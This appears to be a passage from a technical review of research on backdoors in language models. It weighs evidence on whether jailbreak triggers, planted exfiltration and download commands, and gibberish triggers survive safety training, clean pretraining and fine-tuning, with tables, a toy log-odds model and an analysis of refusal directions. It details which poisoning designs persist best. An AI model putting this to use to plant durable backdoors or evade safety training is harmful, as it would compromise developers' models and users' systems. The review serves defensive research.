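Huang and colleagues found another way a backdoor can go undetected. They studied tool-using agents with backdoors that triggered actions such as deleting a file or transferring money. They planted one backdoor, then fine-tuned the agent to install another with a different trigger and action. This second round imitated a proposed defence in which a developer installs a known backdoor in the hope of overwriting an unknown one.

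This erased the original backdoor in about 56% of cases. In another 19%, the backdoor was rerouted, meaning that the old trigger now set off the new action. The backdoor persisted in 15% and partially survived in 10%. Huang and colleagues counted a backdoor as persistent if its attack success rate was above 15%, so some persistent backdoors had become quite weak.

A test for the original action alone would classify a rerouted backdoor as erased. Huang and colleagues could tell the difference because they had trained the agents to announce that they had recognised a trigger before acting on it. They measured recognition and action separately:

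recognition rate = share of triggered prompts on which the agent announces the trigger

ASR = share of triggered prompts on which the agent performs the action

A high recognition rate with a low attack success rate (ASR) shows that the model still detects the trigger but doesn't carry out the attack. Huang and colleagues produced this combination by training three agents to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the malicious action. Recognition stayed at 100%, and the agents stopped taking the action. A model with an ordinary backdoor doesn't report that it has detected the trigger, so measuring recognition in most models would require examining their internal activity.

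### Jailbreak triggers after further safety training

The experiments described so far used payloads other than compliance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested several existing jailbreak backdoors for comparison with their own attack, and retrained each model on safety data without knowledge of the trigger. They also included a public sleeper-agent model built by other researchers.

| Backdoor | Model | ASR before | ASR after |
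|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger planted by SFT | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Long trigger from an earlier attack | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 14.4% |
| Rando and Tramèr's released RLHF model | Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 28.8% |
| Public sleeper-agent model | Mistral 7B | 93.2% | 92.0% |

The ordinary jailbreak backdoor disappeared even though the safety data did not include its trigger. The model had apparently learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. The long trigger came from work that tried to make backdoors persist, but it still lost most of its effect.

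The RLHF result gives a success rate for a Rando and Tramèr model, a figure their own paper did not report. The increase from 26.9% to 28.8% is only four more harmful answers across the 208 test requests. Some of the 26.9% may also reflect a generally weak tendency to refuse, in which case the trigger accounts for less of the harmful behavior that remained.

The sleeper-agent model barely changed, but it differed from the others in both its base model and its training, so the comparison does not show which of these differences made it persistent. The test also used only 88 requests about code and cybersecurity.

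A jailbreak backdoor can survive safety training if the attacker plants it differently. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) studied participants who may not trust one another but train a model together, each holding some of its layers. They assumed that one of four participants was malicious and could alter only its own quarter of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The other three were fine-tuning the model on finance conversations. The trigger was again the word SUDO.

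With the trigger, the finished model gave harmful answers to 94% of unsafe requests, compared with 20% for a model fine-tuned without the attack. After a final round of safety training, the trigger still worked on just over 60% of requests. Persistence was about 54% if that training left the baseline at 20%, or about 81% if it reduced the baseline to zero.

The safety training drew on the same dataset of harmful requests as the attack, which should have made the backdoor easier to remove. But the same training completely erased a simpler version with the same trigger and payload, so persistence depended on how the attacker had planted the backdoor as well as on what it did. The model was also very small by current standards, and the attacker could edit its parameters directly, which someone who only contributes data cannot do.

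### Coding agents

After an attacker alters a model, others may train it for purposes besides safety. For example, a company might download an open-weight model and train it for a particular job without looking for a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues tested this with agents that fix software bugs. Their trigger was a comment in the code that the agent reads, and their payload was a command that sends secret credentials to the attacker.

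Researchers planted the backdoor in three models using 2,345 pairs of examples, with the trigger present in one example of each pair and absent from the other. To simulate an honest developer, they then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 records of successful bug fixes and trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded solving the task.

| Parameters | ASR after planting | ASR after SFT | ASR after reinforcement learning |
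|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT weakened the backdoor, and reinforcement learning weakened it hardly any further. One reason may be that reinforcement learning changed the models less. It ran for 150 steps, compared with 3,000 for SFT, and its learning rate peaked at one hundredth of the SFT rate. The reward also depended only on the task, so it did not specifically train the model to unlearn a behaviour that did not come up.

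The level at which the backdoor settled was not very stable. With an earlier split of the data, the same procedure left an ASR of 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model after SFT. Neither experiment would let a developer predict how much of a backdoor would remain after a given amount of clean training.

More supervised fine-tuning on the same records helped only slightly, reducing the 7B model's attack success rate from 20% to 17% after another 3,100 steps. Training from near that point on new records reduced it to 2%. The new records came from failed bug fixes, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. Still, more training on the same data seems to be a poor way to remove a backdoor.

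The 30B model solved 101 of 300 test problems before the attack and only 20 after it. A developer who compared the attacked model with the original would have noticed that something was wrong, though not necessarily that the model had a backdoor.

### Real but too weak to use

A surviving backdoor may be too unreliable to be very useful. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the 7B model produced the payload on only 2 of 100 prompts after all the training. An unpoisoned model would be very unlikely to send credentials to that address, so even two cases are good evidence that the backdoor still exists.

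Hu and colleagues reported a similarly weak effect for one of their pretraining triggers, a rare string of characters. In their 4-billion-parameter model, the trigger's Pass@32 at the end of training, meaning the rate at which at least one of 32 tries produced the payload, was 10.5%. If every prompt were equally vulnerable and the tries were independent, the chance on a single try would be about 0.35%. Models without the poison never produced the payload.

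The value of such an effect to an attacker depends on the payload and the number of tries. An attacker whose trigger sits in a popular code library might reach thousands of agents, and a single stolen password could be enough. Someone using a jailbreak trigger has to keep asking, and each failed request gives the developer another chance to notice. If the trigger works only 2% of the time, an ordinary jailbreak might well be more useful.

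A weak jailbreak backdoor is also harder to detect than a weak backdoor with a fixed command, because models sometimes comply with harmful requests even without the trigger. If a model answered 3% of harmful requests without the trigger and 5% with it, a tester who already knew the trigger would need about 1,500 requests in each condition to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Most of the tests described here used between 88 and 208 requests.

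## Whether triggers planted in pretraining reach the finished model

A backdoor that enters through web text has to survive every later stage of training. *Sleeper Agents* did not test this, because Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining. The most direct test is to pretrain a model from scratch on poisoned text and then put it through the remaining stages, but this is expensive and few researchers have done it.

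### Four attacks on OLMo

Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2024. They used the code for OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3, to pretrain models at five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo run, with 0.1% of them poisoned. For SFT they used a dataset of helpful conversations, plus the preferred responses from the Anthropic preference dataset that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned in their own experiment. Some of those responses are unsafe, so they used a safety classifier to filter those out. They then ran DPO on the same two datasets.

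The researchers tried four attacks, each on a separate set of models. Three used a trigger. In one, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, in another to make it repeat its prompt, and in the third to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger and aimed to change what the model told all users, for example by making it say that HP printers are better than Epson's or that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

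All the poisoned documents were written as conversations between a user and an assistant. Chat models use special markers to separate the turns, and an outside attacker can't know which markers a developer will choose. Zhang, Rando and colleagues therefore copied the formats of five existing models. None of these matched the format they used in post-training, so a successful backdoor had to work in a format that had never appeared with the trigger.

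Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after SFT and DPO. The trigger for gibberish output worked on up to 100% of prompts, and without it the poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to produce gibberish. Poisoning 0.01% of the pretraining data worked about as well for this attack as the 0.1% used for the others, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion.

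The researchers compared the prompt-repeating trigger with a hand-written request to a clean model, measuring how much of the prompt each revealed. The trigger did slightly worse at 604 million parameters and better in the larger models. Its advantage grew when the attacker could sample several answers and keep the best.

The attack on beliefs covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. The models consistently favoured the attacker's answer on questions absent from the poisoned data. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers only checked which of two prepared answers had the higher probability under the model. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, a similar bias towards one company mostly disappeared after clean fine-tuning, but their poisoning rate was a hundredth as high.

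### What happened to the jailbreak trigger

In the fourth attack, the most relevant one here, Zhang, Rando and colleagues added the trigger to harmful requests from the Anthropic dataset and paired them with harmful answers. After post-training, they tested the models on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, and used a classifier to count unsafe answers. With the trigger, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean models. The researchers concluded that ordinary safety fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor.

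"Overwrites" may be too strong, because the trigger still changed the models' behaviour drastically, often making their answers repetitive or meaningless. In one published example, the clean model gave a safe reply to a triggered request, while the poisoned model produced confused text with hints of unsafe content. In another, the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model began as if to comply, then became incoherent.

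As with the "Sure" backdoors, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on whether the trigger prevents a refusal and whether a harmful answer follows. The published results give only the share of unsafe answers, so they don't show which part failed. A model that no longer responded to the trigger would be safe from this attack, but one that still stopped refusing and couldn't write a usable answer might become dangerous with better training.

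Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a behavior as complex as answering unsafe prompts coherently, and that a more capable model trained on enough poisoned data might learn it. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of that size.

### A planted command that survived

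Two years later, some of the same researchers tested a different payload. Hu and colleagues pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all using Qwen3's design, on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poison. They then used unpoisoned data to turn each model into an agent that writes command-line instructions. SFT used about 150,000 examples, including 15,096 safety examples from the same Anthropic dataset. DPO used 9,369 safety preferences from that dataset, and a final round of reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks with checkable answers.

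The payload was a command to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The model only has to memorise this one fixed command, and the attacker can change what the command does on the user's computer at any time by replacing the script.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other, which they call an ordinary-string trigger, was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on a targeted company's computers, so the attacker would not need to insert anything after the model's release.

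These results were measured at the end of the pipeline and averaged over three training runs. They are for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison. Pass@1 is the share of individual responses that contain the command.

| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 | Range of Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
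| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |

The command appears on 50.9% of single tries, which is well below the Pass@32 of 92.7% but still high. If all prompts were equally vulnerable and the tries independent, a single-try rate of only 7.9% would give the same Pass@32. The real rate is much higher because the successes cluster, with some prompts producing the command nearly every time and others rarely. Successes also cluster for the rare string, whose single-try rate of 1.8% is about five times what those assumptions would imply.

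The average rose with model size for both triggers. Every model was trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, which makes this a cleaner comparison of sizes than most. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. But individual runs varied widely, and the best 0.6-billion-parameter run with the ordinary string scored higher than the worst 1.7-billion-parameter run.

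The backdoor mostly emerged during SFT. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary string, average Pass@32 was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The pretraining average was raised by one outlier among the three base models, which produced the command on 85.0% of prompts, while the lowest did so on 1.3%. A developer who tested the base model might therefore catch this backdoor in one training run and miss it in another.

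After post-training, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of responses when the researchers removed the rare-string trigger from its test prompts. The ordinary-string trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned data. After SFT, the 4-billion-parameter model's Pass@32 was 92.0% on these new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned data.

The gap between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, is harder to interpret because the requests differed too. The ordinary-string requests asked the agent to set up software, at least some of them using a remote script. For the rare string, the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. The command therefore suited the ordinary-string requests much better, which may explain part of the gap. The poison still caused the behaviour, since clean models never gave the attacker's address. The matched tests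 without a trigger covered only the rare-string requests, so it is unclear how often a setup request with another company's name in the path would produce the command.

### Demonstrating a behaviour or stating it as fact

How the attacker wrote the poison mattered even more than the trigger. In what Hu and colleagues call demonstration-based poisoning, each document is a sample conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had written all their poison this way. In declaration-based poisoning, a document states the link between trigger and payload in ordinary prose, as an established fact.

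| Trigger, 4-billion-parameter model | Demonstrated | Stated as fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 3.2% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.0% | 10.5% |

The percentages are Pass@32 after the full pipeline. Hu and colleagues argue that a demonstration teaches the model a pattern of response, which post-training can easily overwrite because it consists largely of other conversations that teach different patterns. In their account, a statement teaches the model something closer to a belief about what a situation calls for, so clean training can teach the model to use a command line without correcting that belief. They based the idea on earlier work in which models fine-tuned on documents asserting a false fact went on to act as if it were true.

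This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of poison also differed in format and variety. The demonstrations used 32 chat formats, none of which matched the finished agent's, while the statements were prose and had no chat format to match. The statements were also written in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20. These differences could account for part of the statements' advantage, and the experiment does not separate them from the effect of stating the link as a fact.

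Demonstrations were enough to make the gibberish and prompt-repeating triggers persist in the OLMo models, so they are not always weak. Those payloads don't require a model to remember anything specific, whereas the planted command includes an exact address, which a few lines of dialogue may not teach well.

The result is bad news for developers in one respect, because a filter can find web text laid out like a chat transcript much more easily than prose that resembles ordinary technical writing.

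### With less poison

A poisoning rate of 0.1% means about 500,000 poisoned documents in the training data, which is a lot for an outsider to place. Hu and colleagues tested lower rates for the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run at each rate.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
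| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, about seven in 10,000 responses contained the command when the trigger was present, and none did on the same tasks without it, so the backdoor was real but very weak. It was slightly stronger than the backdoor produced by 20 times as much poison, a difference the researchers attributed to chance in single runs.

Chance may account for much of the difference between another pair of results. With 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had a Pass@32 of 20.8% for the rare string. The 4-billion-parameter model saw the same number of poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens and reached 0.8%. Repeated runs varied so much that this difference may not be evidence against either the trend towards greater vulnerability in larger models or the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters,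 although it appears to contradict both. There are too few experiments to establish a minimum dose.

Hu and colleagues show that the well-known figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to this attack. They trained five models with 250 poisoned documents each, covering all three sizes and both triggers, and none produced the command in any test after SFT.

### Clean pretraining wears a backdoor down slowly

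Souly and colleagues studied how further pretraining on clean text affects their German-switching backdoor in Pythia. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they trained for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. They did this for three poisoning setups, which differed in how many poisoned examples each poisoned batch contained and how often such batches appeared.

The attack success rate declined slowly, at a different pace for each arrangement. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A developer who compared backdoors soon after the poisoning stopped could therefore misjudge which would last longer.

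In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues inserted five batches made up entirely of poison near the end of Pythia's training, then completed the run with clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between clean steps 100 and 1,000 as between clean steps 10 and 100.

Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. At first, strings similar to the trigger sometimes set it off, but this soon stopped, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that this favours attackers whose poison appears early, because the clean training that follows makes the backdoor harder to detect.

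The periods of clean training in these experiments were short. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, 1,700 steps is just over 1% of Pythia's full training. But poisoned documents posted on the web would probably be scattered through the whole corpus, and the model would keep training on them until pretraining ended, so post-training would be the only long period without poison.

Clean data can also weaken a compliance trigger even if it contains no refusals. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with harmless instructions, the attack success rate fell to almost zero after 100,000 examples.

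### A link that never appears in the data

The attacks described so far all put the trigger and the payload in the training text, where a developer could in principle search for them. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, showed that a model can learn a response to a secret prompt even if neither the prompt nor the response is in its data. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that a company had trained a model on their text.

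Training on any text nudges a model's parameters in a particular direction, given by the gradient of the loss. Bouaziz and colleagues first calculated this gradient for the secret prompt and response. They then searched for a different text with a similar gradient, by maximising

cos( ∇L(secret), ∇L(poison) )

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training on the poisoned text therefore changes the parameters roughly as training on the secret pair would. The calculation requires a model like the developer's, with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), but poison made with a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes.

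The researchers pretrained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. They counted how often the correct secret token was among the model's most likely predictions, up to the top 20. For the largest model, the chance of an unpoisoned model scoring as well was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

That number is overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on the poison, but it does not measure how reliably a trigger would work in an attack. The secret responses were only one to ten random tokens long, and producing them is far simpler than complying with harmful requests. Bouaziz and colleagues left post-training to future work. The poisoned text was also garbled, and a standard quality classifier rated all of it as low quality. If someone made such text read naturally, searching the corpus for the trigger would be useless.

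### The results side by side

| Experiment | Payload | Trigger | Parameters | Poison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Gibberish | Fixed string | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.001–0.1%, demonstrated | Survived SFT and DPO, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Repeating the prompt | Fixed string | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1%, demonstrated | Survived SFT and DPO |
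| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Altered beliefs | None | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1%, demonstrated | Survived SFT and DPO |
| Zhang, Rando and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | Fixed string | 604 million to 7 billion | 0.1%, demonstrated | No measurable rise in unsafe answers; output disturbed |
| Hu and colleagues | Fixed command | Ordinary string | 4 billion | 0.1%, stated | 92.7% Pass@32 after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning |
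| Hu and colleagues | Fixed command | Rare string | 4 billion | 0.1%, stated | 10.5% Pass@32 after the same stages |
| Hu and colleagues | Fixed command | Rare string | 4 billion | 0.0005%, stated | 1.4% Pass@32 after the same stages |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Three-word phrase | 6.9 billion | Added to a partly trained model | Declined slowly on clean text |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | Random tokens | Random tokens | 135 million to 1.4 billion | Under 0.005%, indirect | Learned in pretraining; no post-training test |

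As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to show a jailbreak trigger planted in pretraining surviving a full safety pipeline. The OLMo experiment seems to be the only one to test this from scratch, and its trigger failed.

Later work on related attacks does not fill the gap. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the gibberish and prompt-repeating attacks in a new pretraining run, but without a jailbreak trigger or any safety tuning. The anonymous paper *PermaFrost-Attack* presents a compliance trigger as a threat to pretraining, but its pipeline plants the trigger by fine-tuning a model on pairs from Anthropic's preference dataset. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report a jailbreak backdoor that withstood every defence they tried, but they planted it in a model that was already safety-trained.

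### Why the jailbreak failed and the command succeeded

An obvious explanation is that safety training opposes one payload and not the other. In the OLMo experiment, the poison paired harmful requests from the Anthropic dataset with harmful answers, and safety training paired requests from the same dataset with safe ones. The safety examples didn't contain the trigger, but they all trained the model to do the opposite of the payload. Hu and colleagues also used this dataset for safety training, but nothing in it concerned downloading scripts. Their DPO stage used only safety preferences, and it left the command backdoor almost unchanged.

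Souly and colleagues tested a simplified form of this idea, with answering in German as a stand-in for harmful behaviour. They trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. They also planted a similar backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo by fine-tuning, and 100 such examples reduced its attack success rate to below 30%. Disabling the compliance trigger in Llama took far more examples, 100,000 harmless ones, although the models and payloads were different.

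Conflict with the post-training data can't be the whole explanation, because gibberish payloads survived too. Every coherent answer in that data conflicts with a gibberish payload at least as plainly as a refusal conflicts with a harmful payload.

The difference may come from how the model behaves without the trigger. A base model hardly ever responds to an ordinary prompt with gibberish, so clean examples give it little to unlearn. It does tend to continue a harmful request with harmful text, as Souly and colleagues note. During pretraining, the jailbreak trigger therefore precedes text the model would probably have written anyway, so training does little to teach the model that the trigger matters. Safety training then changes its response to harmful requests in general, including those with the trigger. Poisoned fine-tuning data differs because it also contains refusals. No experiment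 has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the result could change as web text includes more conversations in which chatbots refuse requests.

Ersoy and colleagues showed that a compliance payload can survive safety training when the attacker has more control, in their case the ability to alter a model's parameters during post-training.

The models' limited ability is another possible reason. To run the planted command, a model only has to reproduce one memorised line, while a jailbroken model has to write a new, coherent answer to each request. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether behaviours that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as well. The OLMo models' incoherent answers fit this explanation. But the clean model in the published comparison answered the same triggered prompt noticeably more coherently, so limited ability doesn't fully explain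 the incoherence.

The style of the poison may matter as much as the payload. The jailbreak poison consisted of demonstrations, while the command that survived so well was planted with statements. When Hu and colleagues planted the command with demonstrations instead, the 4-billion-parameter model produced it in only 0.1% of responses to the ordinary string and almost never in response to the rare one. When both were planted with demonstrations, then, the command did little better than the jailbreak. Nobody appears to have tested a compliance trigger planted with statements.

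Measurement may also explain some of the contrast, because a weak jailbreak backdoor is harder to detect than a weak backdoor with a fixed command. The OLMo result rules out a strong jailbreak trigger in those models, but not a weak one.

Experiments on small research models can't show how these backdoors behave at the scale of a commercial model. Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that developers test this by adding harmless backdoors to their own large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and checking which still work in the finished model.

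## Why a planted correlation can outlast a natural one

The word "nobody" became a trigger in a sentence classifier by accident, through the habits of the people who wrote its training data, while researchers planted SUDO on purpose. Planted links may resist later training better than accidental ones, which may be why some backdoors survive so much clean training.

The strong form of this claim is that if a planted correlation and a natural one are equally common in the training data and equally strong when a round of clean training begins, the planted one should usually keep more of its effect. The weaker form is only that an attacker can plant a correlation that lasts longer than most natural ones, which is much easier to defend because the attacker can choose a rarer or stronger trigger.

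Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit the examples, regardless of why anyone included them. Two correlations with identical statistics should therefore last equally long, even if one was planted and the other is natural. The claim that a planted correlation can outlast a natural one depends on differences that planting tends to produce in the data.

An attacker can make the trigger appear only with the payload, so the training data contains no exceptions to the link. The attacker can also pick a string that nobody else uses, so later clean data never contradicts the link. Accidental links usually involve ordinary words, which keep appearing in later data. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes one such link in the data that developers use to train AI agents to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Phrases such as "ignore instructions" are common in the attacks and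 rare in the harmless examples, so models learn to react to the phrases. Attacks that avoid these phrases then get through, and models refuse harmless text that contains them. Developers could weaken the link by adding such cases to the training data.

Variety may help too. Hu and colleagues spread their planted command over 10,000 technical topics so that the model would not tie it to one setting, but they did not measure how much this helped.

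Finally, an attacker can try several designs and keep the one that lasts, whereas nobody selects accidental links for durability. Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared two versions of a jailbreak backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B that differed in one part of the training objective. Before any defence, the trigger worked on 98.6% of requests in the first version and 96.2% in the second. After safety training that did not include the trigger, it worked on 98.1% in the first and 0% in the second. An attacker who measured only the initial success rates would have seen little difference.

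### A toy model

A very small model shows how much of this follows from simple arithmetic. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let p be the probability that a chatbot complies with a harmful request, and suppose

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b · t

The left-hand side is the log-odds of complying. The number a is the chatbot's general tendency to comply, t is 1 if the request contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the strength of the trigger. Suppose b is 10 and safety training uses only requests without the trigger.

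| | a | Complies without the trigger | Complies with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 2 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| After safety training | −4 | 2% | 99.8% |
| After far more safety training | −12 | 0.0006% | 12% |

b stays at 10 throughout safety training. When the correct response is a refusal, the loss is −log(1 − p), and its slope is p with respect to a and p · t with respect to b. Without the trigger, t is 0, so the example does not change b.

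Safety training can still erase the backdoor by pushing a so low that the model refuses even when the trigger is present. Triggered compliance drops below 50% once a is below −10. But this is slow, because each refusal example lowers a in proportion to p, and p shrinks as the model becomes safer, from 0.88 when a is 2 to 0.018 when a is −4. At a constant learning rate, getting from 2 to −12 takes about 2,700 times as much training as getting from 2 to −4. A developer who measured only refusals of requests without the trigger would stop long before −12, because the model already refuses 98% of them at −4.

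An exception, meaning a refusal example that contains the trigger, has a much larger effect. When a is −4, a single exception has a slope of 0.998, about 55 times that of an ordinary refusal, and it changes b as well as a. Even a few exceptions can therefore weaken a link considerably, so the argument depends heavily on their being rare. Their large effect also fits with how easily developers can train a backdoor away once they know the trigger.

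The same arithmetic applies to planting. An example of triggered compliance raises b in proportion to 1 − p. While b is still 0, 1 − p is 0.12 when a is 2 and 0.98 when a is −4. This is consistent with what Zhang, Rando and colleagues found when they planted a jailbreak trigger in pretraining, before their models had learned to refuse, and it failed.

### Shared features

Real networks have no separate parameter b that safety training doesn't change. Suppose half of the trigger's strength comes from its own connection, and the other half from a general tendency to agree, which ordinary harmful requests also activate. Safety training can weaken that tendency even if the trigger never appears in the training data. If training eliminates the tendency while a falls to −4, triggered compliance falls to 73%. If all of the trigger's strength depended on the tendency, triggered compliance would fall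 to 2%, the same as without the trigger.

Results from a real model suggest that some of this happens. Zhang, Sun and colleagues kept training their more durable model on safety data without the trigger and tracked its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Safety training | ASR with the trigger | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
| 3 epochs | 98.1% | 42.3% |
| 5 epochs | 85.6% | 41.8% |
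| 7 epochs | 4.3% | 38.1% |

The log-odds of triggered compliance fell by about 7 when training went from three epochs to seven. In the toy model with b fixed, a drop that large would take more than a thousand times as much training, but seven epochs is only a little over twice as much as three. So the extra training probably weakened the trigger itself. The model's general ability also fell, so the extra training may have damaged the model enough to disrupt the payload too.

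Sharing features with other behaviours can also protect a correlation. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) studied several kinds of backdoor, including triggers that make a model refuse harmless requests. These refusal backdoors were harder to suppress than the others, probably because they reuse parts of the network that legitimate refusals also need. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) makes a similar point in its title about triggers that take over the circuits a model uses for language. A developer can't remove such features without losing behaviour they want to keep. The premise that natural correlations are fragile because they share features is therefore weaker than it looks, since the effect of sharing depends on whether later training changes the shared feature or preserves it.

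### How a trigger might switch off refusal

For a jailbreak backdoor, the most important shared feature is refusal itself. As *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) summarises, Arditi and colleagues found in 13 open-weight chat models that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. They estimated the direction as

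r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing the activations' component along r made them comply with harmful requests while keeping their general abilities. The optimised suffixes of Zou and colleagues also worked by suppressing this component.

A planted trigger can do the same. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that their trigger consistently weakened the refusal signal in a backdoored model. If a trigger subtracts a fixed amount from one signal, the toy model describes it fairly well. Safety training strengthens the signal for all harmful requests, and the backdoor survives as long as the trigger subtracts more than the training adds.

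But one direction doesn't fully account for refusal. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen models with about 4 billion parameters and a backdoor that changed the sentiment of their answers. The researchers removed the main refusal direction, three other directions, or all four, and measured how often the models still refused.

| Directions removed | Gemma refuses | Qwen refuses |
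|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| The main refusal direction | 48.4% | 69.5% |
| Three further directions | 26.6% | 59.4% |
| All four | 18.0% | 43.8% |

Removing the same amount along random directions also reduced refusals, but by less. Adding the main direction to the activations on requests the models had answered raised refusals from about 1% to between 34% and 38%. A strong refusal signal along this direction therefore wasn't enough to restore refusal on most of these requests.

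This matters for persistence because safety training could build up a part of refusal that the trigger was never trained to suppress. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to spread refusal across several independent directions, and none of the ordinary jailbreak prompts it tested suppressed all of them at once. But a trigger planted after such training might be able to suppress every direction, because training on the poisoned examples rewards whatever produces compliance.

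### Fast learning and shallow safety

Backdoors may also last because models learn them early and thoroughly. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of a standard set of small images with each of nine attacks. The classifier's loss always fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. The more successful the attack, the faster the loss on poisoned images fell. A fixed pattern is easier to recognise than an object such as a horse, and the researchers argue that an attack can work with little poison only if it is easy to learn.

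It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Wan and colleagues' mislabelled examples stood out early in training for their high loss rather than low loss. Their model had already learned a good deal about sentiment in pretraining, so it had to learn the mislabelled examples as exceptions, whereas the image classifier had learned nothing comparable beforehand.

Learning a link quickly also doesn't make it permanent. Li, Koren and colleagues used the speed to defend against backdoors. They set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss early in training, then trained the model to get those images wrong. This reduced the backdoors' success rate to roughly chance. Most of the images they set aside contained the trigger, so the training weakened the link directly, despite its strength.

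Weaknesses in safety training are a better-supported explanation. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. One sign of this is the prefilling attack, in which someone writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Safe Data* that prefilling generally works better than manipulating the prompt. If safety training teaches the model to open with a refusal but leaves it able to give a harmful answer, a trigger only has to change how the response begins.

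This makes a jailbreak trigger easy to plant, but it may also make an ordinary one easy to remove, because safety training has most of its effect on the opening tokens, where the trigger has to act. Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared a backdoored model's probabilities for the first token of its response with and without the trigger. The two sets of probabilities were very different before further safety training and much closer afterwards, when the trigger had also lost most of its effect. The researchers caution that this association doesn't show that the change at the first token caused the backdoor to fail.

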